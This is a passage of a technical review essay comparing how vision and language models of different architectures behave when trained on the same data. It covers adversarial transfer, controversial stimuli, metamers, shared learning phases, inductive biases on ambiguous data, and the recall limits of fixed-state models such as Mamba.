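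The transfer rate depends on how researchers make the examples, so a low rate does not prove that two networks have little in common. *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (2021) found only moderate transfer from transformers to convolutional networks with conventional methods, but its own method consistently improved it. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports high success rates on both families with a method designed to work across them. A low rate for one method shows only that the alterations it found depend on features the other network lacks or uses differently.

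Transfer also depends on how the first network was trained. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), examples made with adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made with normally trained ones, within and between the two architecture families. Perhaps adversarial training makes a network depend less on patterns that other networks ignore.

### Images on which two models disagree

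Transfer reveals errors that networks have in common. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, looked for the opposite: images that two models confidently put in different classes, which they call controversial stimuli. Suppose the goal is an image that model A reads as a 7 and model B as a 3. The image's score is the smallest of four numbers:

- A's probability that the image contains a 7
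- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 3
- B's probability that it contains a 3
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 7

If A gives the 7 a probability of 0.95 and the 3 a probability of 0.02, while B gives the 7 a probability of 0.15 and the 3 a probability of 0.90, the score is 0.85. The program starts from noise and changes the pixels to raise the score, and the threshold for success is 0.75. At least one of the two models must be wrong about any image that meets the threshold, so the search does not need the correct label.

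The first experiment used nine models trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that many kinds of model classify almost perfectly. They included convolutional networks, recurrent networks and generative models, which learn what images of each digit look like. The models seldom disagreed on ordinary test digits. But for each of the 36 pairs of models, the search found an image that one model classified as a 7 and the other as a 3.

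When both models were ordinary classifiers, which learn only to match images with labels, the resulting images usually looked meaningless to people. One of these classifiers still detected digits in them, even though it had also trained on images that were not digits. When an ordinary classifier was paired with a generative model, the image was almost always a recognizable digit, and people gave it the same label as the generative model.

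Thirty people then rated how likely each digit was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary images of digits. A generative model called ABS predicted their ratings best, but no model predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other participants' ratings did.

A second experiment, with seven CIFAR-10 models and 60 people, included two models with the same convolutional architecture. One was trained only to classify, while the other, JEM-20, also learned which images are likely to occur and adjusted its representation of each image before classifying it. JEM-20 predicted people's judgments significantly better than the plain classifier and the other five models. The different training objective and the added adjustment step changed the model's behavior even though the architecture was the same.

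These experiments cannot isolate the effect of architecture. Golan and colleagues used one trained copy of each model, so there is no baseline for how much copies of the same model would disagree if trained from different random seeds. The models also differed in how they were trained. One CIFAR-10 model, for example, was first trained on ImageNet. But several of the digit models learned from the same standard dataset and still confidently disagreed, which shows that a dataset does not determine a model's answer to every possible image.

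### Images that only one model recognizes

A network can also respond almost identically to two images that look completely different to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created such pairs by recording a network's activations for a natural image at one stage of processing, then adjusting random noise until it produced nearly the same activations. The adjusted noise is called a model metamer of the natural image. Later stages receive almost the same numbers for both images, so the network gives them the same label.

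Metamers made from a network's early stages resemble the original image, but many from late stages look like noise. People sorted metamers from five standard ImageNet networks into 16 categories, and did little better than guessing on those from the latest stages. Recognition also declined at late stages for five models pretrained on larger datasets. Training on stylized images did not improve recognition either.

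Feather and colleagues showed metamers from a standard ResNet-50 to 28 other vision models. Like people, the models generally failed to recognize metamers from late stages. Across all the networks, people and other models largely recognized the same metamers. Feather and colleagues conclude that networks have idiosyncratic invariances, meaning that each ignores some changes to an image that other networks do not.

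"Idiosyncratic" could mean specific to an architecture, a training method or a single set of weights. The 28 models varied in both architecture and training, so their average performance does not separate these causes. There is no seed baseline, which would require showing one network's metamers to copies of it trained with new seeds.

Two narrower comparisons show that training and architecture can each matter. Adversarially training ResNet-50, without changing its architecture, made its metamers easier for other models to recognize. Adding filters to AlexNet to prevent distortion when the network shrinks its internal images had a similar effect on metamers from intermediate stages. Feather and colleagues infer that adversarial training removes invariances specific to the model, since adding new ones would have made the metamers harder for other models to recognize. Removing these invariances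 could also explain why adversarial examples made with adversarially trained networks fool other models more often.

If these invariances differ between networks, an image that matches several networks at once should reflect few of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, using groups of networks trained on ImageNet. Late-stage metamers made with a single network were unrecognizable, but those made with four convolutional networks (AlexNet, two ResNets and ConvNeXt) were recognizable.

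Combining four standard transformers worked less well, and the resulting late-stage metamers looked neither natural nor recognizable. Perhaps transformers share invariances that convolutional networks lack, so matching several transformers does not remove those invariances. The optimization may also be less effective on transformers.

### How much this matters for ordinary images

Late-stage metamers do not occur in ordinary photo collections, and differences between models on these images are a poor guide to how the models perform on more common kinds of unfamiliar image. Across 26 vision models, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between how well people recognized a model's final-stage metamers and how well the model performed on unusual images. The correlations were −0.16 for a benchmark of corrupted photographs and −0.17 for the altered images that Geirhos and colleagues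 assembled in 2021.

Models also rank differently on controversial stimuli than on natural images. ABS predicted people's responses best overall in the digit experiment, but ordinary classifiers did better on the ordinary digits. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, the best predictor was VGG-16, a conventional convolutional network, rather than JEM-20.

The non-robust features behind many adversarial examples also help networks classify unaltered photographs. Two networks that share these features may therefore make some of the same mistakes on ordinary images, for reasons that people cannot see.

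Adversarial examples matter mainly when someone is trying to mislead a classifier. A second model from another family may catch some of the examples that fool the first, but it offers less protection if the attacker designed them to fool both families.

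## Language models of different architectures trained on identical text

Language models allow a more closely controlled comparison than most of the image classifiers did. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen trained small transformer (Pythia), Mamba and RWKV models on the same text for *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They called these the Parc models, short for "parallel architecture".

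Six random seeds for each of the three architectures gave 18 models, and the three models that shared a seed trained on the same passages at the same steps. Each model trained for 4,000 steps of about half a million tokens, or 2.1 billion tokens in total.

To compare predictions, the researchers took about 78,000 English sentences absent from the training text and cut each one off at a randomly chosen word. They recorded the logarithm of the probability each model gave to that word. From step 80 on, these log-probabilities had a correlation of at least 0.93 between models at the same step, across both seeds and architectures.

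Because this bound covers both kinds of pair, it does not show how much architecture adds to the differences between seeds. The correlation could be 0.93 for both kinds, or it could be 0.99 between copies of one architecture and 0.93 between different architectures. In the second case, copies would share 98% of their variance and different architectures 86%, which would be a sizable effect of architecture. A fair comparison would also use different seeds in both kinds of pair, since models of different architectures that share a seed read the text in the same order, which tends to raise their correlation.

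### From word frequency to longer phrases

An n-gram is a sequence of n words. A word's unigram probability is its share of all the words in the corpus. Its 5-gram probability depends on the four words before it. If "a cup of" occurs 1,000 times and "a cup of tea" 300 times, the 4-gram probability of "tea" after "a cup of" is 0.3. When a sequence never occurred in the corpus, Michaelov and colleagues used the probability for the sequence one word shorter, multiplied by 0.4.

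All three architectures went through the same phases. Their predictions first came to resemble unigram probabilities, which are high for common words whatever the context. Their correlation with bigram (two-word) probabilities peaked later, followed by their correlations with progressively longer n-grams. The predictions resembled shorter n-grams less as they came to resemble longer ones. The researchers found the same sequence in existing GPT-2 transformers and in Pythia transformers with 14 million to 12 billion weights, although the timing varied.

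They also tested how well three quantities together predict a model's log-probabilities: the word's unigram probability, its 5-gram probability and its semantic similarity to the preceding words. They measured semantic similarity with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are alike for words used in similar contexts. At its best, a weighted sum of the three explained 86% to 98% of the variance in log-probabilities, depending on the model.

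That peak came early in training, when word frequency had its strongest influence. The fit then dropped sharply but stayed above 50% even for the largest models. The 98% figure therefore describes a model that has learned little beyond which words are common. The largest Pythia models began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks in the last phase, when the three quantities explained less of their behavior.

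The results hardly changed when the researchers calculated the n-grams from a corpus other than the model's training corpus. The models' similarities may therefore come from English text in general rather than from one dataset. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that next-word prediction may be the decisive factor. Betker explains the similarities differently, and the Parc models cannot be used to determine which explanation is right because all 18 were trained on the same corpus.

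### What a correlation of 0.93 can hide

Any two models that have learned which words are common will give "the" a high probability and "lollipop" a low one, and this alone makes their log-probabilities correlate. If the same weighted sum of the three quantities explains a share R² of the variance in each model's log-probabilities, and the unexplained parts are unrelated, then the correlation between the models is R². At the peak R² values of 0.86 to 0.98, the three quantities could produce a correlation of about 0.93 by themselves. The models reached this level by step 80, after only 2% of their training.

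Later in training, the three quantities probably don't explain all of the agreement between models. If they explain 70% of the variance in each model, the unexplained parts must have a correlation of about 0.77 to bring the total to 0.93 (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.77). Some of this extra agreement probably comes from contexts where the next word is easy to predict. Any competent model assigns a high probability to "time" after "once upon a", so easy words raise the correlation between language models much as trivial images raise κ between classifiers.

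A correlation of 0.93 is also compatible with large differences between two models. It could come from a correlation of 0.98 on 95% of words and zero on the other 5%, if both groups of words had the same average and spread. If the log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3, a correlation of 0.93 corresponds to a typical difference of about 1.1 on individual words, which means one model gives a word about three times the probability that the other does.

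The test's design makes some differences harder to detect. The sentences had no capitalized words after the first, which excluded most names, and every test word had to be a single token, which excluded many rare words. The models also saw only part of one sentence, so they did not have to recall anything from much earlier in a text, which is difficult for models with a fixed-size memory.

Models can go through the same phases and still give different answers. The small Pythia transformers went through almost identical phases across seeds, but in the seed experiment described earlier, copies of these models agreed on multiple-choice answers with a kappa of only about 0.5.

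The Mamba and RWKV models also had little training. The existing Pythia transformers were trained on about 300 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many as these models. The Parc experiment cannot show whether the three architectures would remain this similar after that much training.

### The order in which models learn words and grammar

Older architectures show similar regularities. In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four models on the same collection of books and Wikipedia articles. Two were transformers, GPT-2 and BERT, and two were LSTMs, an older recurrent architecture. GPT-2 and one LSTM predicted each word from the words before it. BERT and the other LSTM, a BiLSTM, filled in missing words from the context on both sides. This design helps separate the effect of architecture from the effect of the training task.

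The researchers tracked 611 words from a standard list of children's early vocabulary. They measured a model's surprisal, or loss, on each word and counted the word as learned when surprisal had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest level the model reached.

Word frequency alone explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the models learned a word, compared with 1% in children. All four models learned words such as "and" and "she" early and words such as "giraffe" and "popsicle" late. Their predictions first approached unigram probabilities, then bigram probabilities. The first stage can make predictions of a rare word such as "lollipop" worse than random guessing, because the word's share of the corpus is less than one divided by the vocabulary size.

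The bigram stage is unsurprising in an LSTM because it reads words one after another. Transformers have no built-in bias toward neighboring words, so Chang and Bergen suggest that the stage may be a natural consequence of the task.

The task also explains why, after they accounted for frequency, GPT-2 and the LSTM learned nouns and function words later than verbs and adjectives, while BERT and the BiLSTM did not. GPT-2, BERT and the BiLSTM were slower to learn words that usually occur in long sentences. The LSTM showed no such effect, possibly because it was the least sensitive to context.

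Their results also show how much word frequency can inflate a correlation. The point at which a model learned a word correlated at 0.88 to 0.92 with the model's lowest surprisal at that word. When the researchers removed the effect of frequency from both, the correlation fell to between 0.22 and 0.46. The same adjustment to the Parc correlations would show how much of the 0.93 comes from frequency.

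Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, tested models on BLiMP, which has 1,000 sentence pairs for each of 67 types of grammar. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Two GPT-2 models of different sizes learned the 67 types in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.9 when their overall performance matched. Their results on individual pairs were also similar, with a kappa of 0.83. However, both models have the same basic architecture.

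The evidence across architectures is less direct because the models compared had different training data. Choshen and colleagues compared a small GPT-2 with already trained models, including an LSTM and a much larger GPT-2, and found correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. The small GPT-2 was more similar to the LSTM than to the large GPT-2. The large GPT-2 remained the least similar even after they retrained the small one on a replica of the large one's data.

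A 5-gram model, which relies on counts of word sequences, learned from the same text as the small GPT-2 but was good at different types of grammar, even when the two had similar average accuracy. As with AdaBoost on images, models seem to need similar inductive biases as well as shared data to learn in the same order.

### Larger models with matched training text

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, trained a transformer (Llama) and a Mamba model, each with about 420 million weights, on three collections of text. The table shows the average loss on the correct answers to five tests after about 8 billion tokens of training.

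| Training text | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted material | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Changing the architecture moved the average score by at most 0.16, while changing the text moved Mamba's average by up to 0.87. About two thirds of that 0.87 came from one test, MMLU, a set of exam questions. On two common-sense tests, Mamba did slightly better when trained on C4 than on FineWeb-Edu.

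Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied more than 6,000 saved model versions and found that the training data had by far the largest influence on how losses on one dataset relate to losses on another. They leave open whether this means the models behave alike.

Two models from the Allen Institute for AI can be compared token by token at a larger scale. Olmo 3 7B is a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid 7B combines attention with recurrent layers. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), both have 7 billion weights and learned from 6 trillion tokens. Their benchmark scores are close. The transformer scored 54.6 in mathematics and 30.9 in programming, and the hybrid scored 55.1 and 32.4.

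In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill compared the losses of a transformer and a hybrid model on the same tokens of prose, program code and web markup. The models had the same tokenizer and closely matched training data and recipes. The hybrid's average loss was 0.032 lower, so it gave the actual next token about 3% more probability on average. In prose, its loss was 0.038 lower on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 lower on function words, such as articles and prepositions.

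Two models can have similar average losses but differ more on individual tokens, with each model doing better on some of them. Word type, frequency, difficulty, position and repetition together explained only about 0.2% of the token-to-token variation in the loss difference between models. Some of the rest may be random variation between training runs, which Li and Merrill couldn't measure because they had only one copy of each model.

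A transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model, each with 1 billion weights, had the same mixture of training data and the same training budget. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent model had about the same average loss, but their losses differed on particular kinds of tokens. The recurrent model did better on content words that did not continue a repeated phrase. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, its loss was 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of the other two models.

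### The randomness of model outputs

The gap between Mamba-2 and three transformer families in *The Randomness Floor*, mentioned earlier, is much larger. For each generated token, its author, Jarosław Hryszko, calculated

1 − H / ln V,

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. The score is 0 if all tokens are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain.

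| | Transformers | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, meaningful prompts | 0.338 | 0.670 |
| Average score, meaningless prompts | 0.297 | 0.620 |
| Standard deviation within a text | 0.44 | 0.15 |

The models also responded differently to temperature, a setting that makes next-token probabilities more even as it increases. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.3 lowered Mamba-2's score from 0.80 to 0.44 but barely changed the transformers' scores.

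The transformers were trained on different data from Mamba-2 and had at least ten times as many weights. Unlike Mamba-2, they were also trained further to follow instructions. Size alone probably does not explain Mamba-2's higher score, because smaller transformers in a pilot study scored even lower than the large ones, at 0.24 to 0.26.

The transformer results look doubtful. Scores can range from 0 to 1, and the reported average is 0.338 with a standard deviation of 0.44. The largest standard deviation possible with that average is 0.47, so most scores must have been close to 0 or 1, with roughly two thirds of them near 0. A score near 0 means that the model assigned about the same probability to nearly every token in its vocabulary, which a working language model should rarely do.

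An error in recording the probabilities could produce this pattern. It could also explain why temperature had so little effect, since changing the temperature leaves perfectly even probabilities the same and barely changes near-certain ones. The gap between Mamba-2 and the transformers is therefore weak evidence about architecture, and the differences in training weaken it further.

### Social biases

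There seems to be little published evidence on whether different architectures acquire the same social biases from the same text. Comparisons of bias scores for Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models trained on the same data are hard to find. The Parc study doesn't fill this gap, because its test sentences excluded text that a classifier rated as likely to be toxic.

The shared n-gram phases give some reason to expect shared biases. If a corpus follows "the nurse said that" with "she" more often than with "he", any model that tracks 5-grams will tend to do the same. It is harder to predict whether architectures also share stereotypes that depend on longer passages.

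One suitable test is *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), a set of sentence pairs covering nine types of bias, including race and gender. It measures how often a model prefers the more stereotypical sentence in a pair. The scoring is designed for models that fill in missing words, such as BERT, and would need adapting for models that predict the next word.

Architectures with equal scores could still have different biases, so a useful comparison would look at individual pairs and include a baseline for differences between seeds. The Parc models are public and have six seeds per architecture, so researchers could make this comparison without training new models.

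## Tasks on which architectures trained on the same data diverge

Small transformer, Mamba and RWKV models trained on the same text agree closely on ordinary sentences. But few ordinary sentences show which rule a model has learned or require it to recall a distant passage exactly. On tasks designed to test either, the architecture often makes a large difference.

### Training data that fit two rules

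To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. This result fits both a rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary (a helping verb such as "does" or "don't") and a rule that moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different questions when another auxiliary comes before the main clause's, as in "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first one gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

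McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained recurrent networks to form questions but left out every question on which the rules differ. The networks saw sentences of this kind only in exercises where they had to repeat them unchanged. After training, the researchers had the networks form the omitted questions and checked the first word, which shows which auxiliary the network moved.

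They combined three recurrent units with three types of attention and trained each combination with 100 random seeds. The SRN is the simplest unit, while the GRU and the LSTM have gates that control what the network retains. Attention gives the network access to the input while it generates the question. Location-based attention selects positions in the input without using their content, while content-based attention uses the content to select them. The table shows the median share of questions that began with the main auxiliary.

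| Recurrent unit | No attention | Location-based attention | Content-based attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | Did not learn the task | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

GRUs and LSTMs with location-based attention mostly learned opposite rules, though practitioners often treat the two architectures as interchangeable. McCoy and colleagues traced part of the difference to a function that keeps the GRU's state between −1 and 1. Part of an LSTM's state has no such limit, which makes counting easier and may favor rules about word order. Adding the limit to the LSTM raised how often it followed the rule not based on word order from 5% to 43%, and removing the limit from the GRU lowered that rate from 78% to 54%.

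Seeds mattered too, and copies of the SRN with content-based attention ranged from 17% to 90%.

Networks that preferred the main auxiliary did not necessarily have a general grasp of grammar. In a second task, the networks had to put sentences like "My zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. The verb could agree with its subject ("swims") or with the nearest noun ("swim"), and the training data again fit both rules. Every one of these networks that learned the task made the verb agree with the nearest noun. The only network that used sentence structure in both tasks was one whose computations followed each sentence's correct grammatical tree, which the researchers supplied.

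These preferences disappeared when the training data included examples that showed which rule was correct. A plain GRU and the tree-based network then both chose the right first word every time, whichever rule the examples supported. Both architectures can therefore learn either rule, and they differ only when the data fit both.

*What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020) extended this type of test to convolutional networks and transformers, using very small training sets. In one task, the only training example had 40 copies of one symbol as input and 40 copies of another as output. Given 38 copies of the input symbol, a network that has learned to count writes 38 symbols, while one that has memorized the output writes 40.

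In another task, the networks learned to output the middle symbol, which is also the fifth, of nine-symbol strings. They were then tested on strings of other lengths. In the last task, they learned a partner for each of 40 symbols. For 36 of those symbols, they also learned that "thrice" means writing the partner three times, and they were then tested on "thrice" with the other four. The table shows the most common rule for each design and the share of 100 seeds that followed it perfectly. The other seeds followed neither rule perfectly.

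| Training data | LSTM without attention | LSTM with attention | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 symbols in, 40 out | Count (100%) | Count (99%) | Repeat memorized output (over 90%) | Repeat memorized output (over 97%) |
| 20 symbols in, 40 out | Double (94%) | Double (98%) | Repeat memorized output (100%) | Repeat memorized output (100%) |
| Nine symbols in, middle one out | Middle (5%) | Middle (30%) | Fifth (100%) | Middle (69%) |
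| "Thrice" with 36 of 40 symbols | None | None | Write three times (75%) | Write once (82%) |

In the first two rows, nearly all LSTMs followed one rule and nearly all transformers followed the other, so random seeds cannot explain the difference. But an architecture does not always favor the same rule. When the single training example mapped 10 symbols to 20, 95% of the LSTMs without attention added ten instead of doubling.

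Training settings can also matter, though only three of the 136 that Kharitonov and Chaabouni tried reversed a preference. They found that networks shifted toward the fifth symbol when trained with less dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. They suggest that this is why McCoy and colleagues, who used little dropout, found LSTMs that followed word order.

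Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, trained Mamba on pairs of symbols, where each symbol stands for an operation on a number. Most pairs meant performing one operation and then the other, but the pair "3 4" had a special meaning, and "4 3" was missing from the training data. Mamba nearly always treated "4 3" as two successive operations and struggled to learn the alternative, that it means the same as "3 4". According to earlier work they cite, a transformer can learn either solution, depending on the size of its starting weights.

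### What a fixed-size memory can hold

Clearer training data cannot remove every difference. If the fixed-size memory, or state, of a recurrent or state-space model has b bits, it can take at most 2^b values. If two strings leave the model in the same state, it will write the same thing after both, so it can copy at most one of them correctly. There are D^L strings of L tokens from a vocabulary of D tokens. If all are equally likely and the model always writes its most probable token, then

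share of strings copied correctly ≤ 2^b / D^L.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a model has a fixed-size state, the size of that state limits how many strings of a given length it can copy, no matter how many weights it has or how much it computes at each step. For example, a model with a 90-bit state can copy at most one in 1,024 of all strings of 100 binary digits. A larger state allows the model to copy longer strings but does not remove the limit.

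A transformer avoids the limit because it keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. The same researchers constructed a two-layer transformer that copies a string by finding where the last n tokens occurred in the original and writing the token that followed them there. This can fail only if the string contains the same n tokens twice. For a random string of L tokens, each drawn from D possibilities, the probability of such a repeat is below L²/D^n. With 300 random letters and n = 5, the bound is 300²/26⁵, or about 0.8%.

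Trained transformers seemed to use a similar method. When Jelassi and colleagues inserted repeated sequences in the strings, one transformer's accuracy held steady for repeats of up to four tokens and fell for longer ones.

In experiments, models with fixed-size states had trouble copying text much shorter than the counting argument's limit. By that argument, a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Mamba needed about 100 times as many examples as transformers to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba and an LSTM dropped to zero accuracy on strings only slightly longer, while transformers' accuracy declined gradually. One transformer, with a position encoding designed for lookup, stayed almost perfect on strings of up to 1,000 letters.

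The order of the information also mattered in another task, where the models had to find a short sequence in a string and write what came after it. Mamba and the LSTM did poorly on strings longer than those in training when they received the sequence after the string. When they received the sequence first, they had little to store, and they did perfectly on longer strings, better than some of the transformers.

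Jelassi and colleagues compared Pythia transformers with Mamba language models, all pretrained on the same text (the Pile) with the same tokenizer. The Mamba models generally had slightly lower loss. But a Pythia model with 410 million weights outperformed a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at finding a person's number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. A model can be better at predicting text on average and still be much worse at exact recall, because exact recall affects only a small share of tokens.

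### Larger models trained on the same data

In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) compared the 8-billion-weight NVIDIA models introduced earlier. They trained a transformer and a Mamba-2 model on 1.1 trillion tokens, then trained new copies of both, along with a hybrid, on 3.5 trillion. The table compares the models' average accuracy on five tests of common sense and science with their accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. In five-shot MMLU, five solved examples precede each question.

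| Test | Training tokens | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-test average | 1.1 trillion | 67.9% | 68.6% | – |
| Five-shot MMLU | 1.1 trillion | 46.3% | 29.2% | – |
| Five-test average | 3.5 trillion | 68.1% | 70.6% | 70.7% |
| Five-shot MMLU | 3.5 trillion | 50.1% | 48.7% | 53.6% |

After the shorter training, Mamba-2 scored little better on MMLU than the 25% expected from guessing, mainly because of the question format. When Waleffe and colleagues left out the lettered options and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full answers, Mamba-2 scored 38.2% and the transformer 39.2%. They conclude that the two models had the same knowledge, and suggest that Mamba-2 had trouble connecting an answer with its letter.

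With 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap shrank from 17 points to 1.4. The longer run also used larger batches and a higher learning rate, so the extra text may not be the only reason the gap shrank. Each model was trained only once, so the remaining 1.4 points could also come from the random seed.

On the phone book task, the transformer was nearly perfect with phone books of up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training sequences. Mamba-2 began to make mistakes at about 500 tokens after the shorter training run, and still could not answer reliably beyond about 1,000 tokens after the longer one. Its wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, so it had stored the entries imprecisely.

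Only four of the hybrid's 56 layers were attention layers, but it answered perfectly on phone books of up to 5,500 tokens. Another version, trained further on longer sequences, handled more than 150,000 tokens. This is consistent with the counting argument, because attention layers keep a record that grows with the text. The hybrid also beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points.

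The hybrid did worse on some questions that required combining several documents, but on one such test, HotpotQA, the ranking depended on the irrelevant text surrounding the relevant documents. With random Wikipedia passages, versions of the two models adapted to longer texts scored 42.2 (hybrid) and 48.6 (transformer). With passages from HotpotQA itself, the hybrid was ahead, 44.0 to 37.3.

### Retrieval failures below the memory limit

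Mamba-2 also made mistakes when Waleffe and colleagues gave it the name before the phone book, even though it then needed to remember only one number. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, traced this failure to the model's gates, which control how much each token changes the state. A layer's gates depend only on that layer's representation of the current token, so the layer can store the right number only if this representation already reflects that the number belongs to the requested name.

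This information took nearly ten layers to become clearly detectable in the representations and several more to show up in the gates, which was too late for some of the layers most important for storing the number. Placing the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled accuracy on long phone books. Copying only the gate values for the ten digits from that version of the prompt to the original produced nearly the same improvement. The state therefore had enough room for the number, but the model often failed to store it.

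Training can also favor memorization over retrieval. Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, analyze a simplified Mamba that has to report the label shown next to an item in its input. Each of P items has a usual label, but the input shows the opposite label with probability ε. The model can memorize the usual labels and be right most of the time, or it can read the input and always be right. Let α be the share of an item's signal that remains in the state when the question comes. At the start of training, reading the input improves faster than memorization if α is greater than about

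√((1 − 2ε) / P).

With 100 items and ε = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.09. Strong gating makes earlier signals fade faster and can push α below this threshold. The model eventually learns to read the input, but learning can take extremely long if the item is far from the question.

Experiments with larger models fit this account. In one retrieval task, models that started with strong gating stayed at 43% accuracy throughout training, the level reached by memorization alone, while those with weaker gating reached perfect accuracy. Tong and colleagues also weakened the gating of a pretrained Mamba model before fine-tuning it to call software tools listed in its prompt. This made the model moderately more accurate and reduced its calls to nonexistent tools. However, weaker gating also lets irrelevant items accumulate in the state. In the synthetic tasks, models with strong gating did better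 on inputs longer than those in training.

One of Mamba's weaknesses comes mainly from its convolution rather than its state. Before each state update, the convolution blends a token with the few tokens before it, giving each position a different weight. Chen and colleagues gave models several orderings of three numbers and asked which one matched a reversed sequence. Mamba had difficulty with this task, which was easy for the transformer. Mamba improved considerably when they added a connection that bypasses the convolution, along with information about token positions.

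Mamba also forgets some kinds of content more than others. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reconstruct passages from Mamba's state. In 256-token passages of news text, the reconstructions left out 50.8% of numbers for a model with 130 million weights and 22.7% for one with 1.4 billion. They were also less accurate for names of organizations, mathematical text and tweets in African American English. Mamba tended to forget the kinds of words that were rarer in its training data, so both the architecture and the dataset seem to influence what it loses. The study did not include a transformer for comparison.

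### Inputs longer than those in training

Transformers have weaknesses that recurrent networks lack. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks with sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested them on sequences of 41 to 500. The table shows the accuracy of the best of ten seeds on four of the tasks.

| Task | Simple recurrent network | LSTM | Transformer | Guessing |
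|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the number of 1s is odd or even | 100% | 100% | 52% | 50% |
| Track a position on a ring | 100% | 100% | 62% | 20% |
| Sort symbols | 28% | 99% | 92% | 20% |
| Write a string twice | 50% | 58% | 53% | 50% |

The first task suits recurrent networks because they can solve it with one bit of memory that flips at every 1. Delétang and colleagues suggest that transformers fail because longer sequences contain positions that did not occur in training. None of these networks could write a long string twice, but a recurrent network with an external memory tape always did so correctly.

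Some of Jelassi and colleagues' transformers did learn to copy strings longer than those in training. Jelassi and colleagues tested many of the same position encodings as Delétang and colleagues, but also tested one designed for lookup. In their main experiments, Delétang and colleagues also did not feed a network's output back into it, which the lookup method requires because it uses the last few tokens written. The ranking of architectures can therefore depend on details that the word "transformer" does not specify.

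### How often ordinary use involves these tasks

These studies do not measure how often people give language models such tasks. Mamba-2's results on the standard tests suggest that short questions rarely expose its memory limit. Jelassi and colleagues also found that the largest Pythia and Mamba models they tested were about equally good at answering questions on short Wikipedia paragraphs, but Mamba's scores fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. Exact recall matters more when someone asks a model to quote a contract, edit existing code or choose from a long list of tools.

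Hybrids make this gap less important in practice. Tong and colleagues note that recent models with recurrent or state-space layers, such as Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3, still rely on attention for retrieval. The largest differences are therefore between transformers and pure state-space models, which are not widely used at large scale.

It is harder to judge how often the choice between two rules matters. A large corpus probably contains examples that settle most common ambiguities, and McCoy and colleagues showed that such examples can override an architecture's bias toward one rule. Architecture should matter more for rare constructions and for fine-tuning on small datasets. Enough weights and training time, which Betker gives as the condition, would not necessarily remove these differences, because neither adds examples that show which rule is right.

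## Whether different architectures memorize the same examples

Some training examples, such as a mislabeled photograph or a random number, fit no general rule, so a network can get them right only by memorizing them. If different architectures memorize the same examples, they behave alike even on these exceptions. Researchers measure memorization in two main ways, which can give opposite results for the same example.

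### Two measures of memorization

Counterfactual memorization is the probability that a network gets an example right after training with that example, minus the probability that it does so after training without it.

Suppose researchers train 1,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the images, so that about 700 of them see an unusual photograph of a bee. If 95% of those networks classify it correctly, but only 20% of the other 300 do, the photograph's memorization score is the difference, 0.75. For a typical photograph of a bee, the rates might be 99% and 97%, a difference of only 0.02, because networks can learn to recognize it from other photographs of bees. The score is also low for an example so hard that networks get it wrong even after training on it.

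In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) used random subsets of this kind because leaving out one image at a time would take millions of training runs. With subsets, every run provides information about every image. After 2,000 runs, the standard error of a score is at most about 0.025.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the measure to text, using the share of tokens a model predicts correctly. They trained 400 transformers, each on a random quarter of about two million news articles. An article in capital letters scored 0.65 on the measure. Two stock-market notices that followed the same template scored only 0.04, because removing one leaves many near-copies in the training set.

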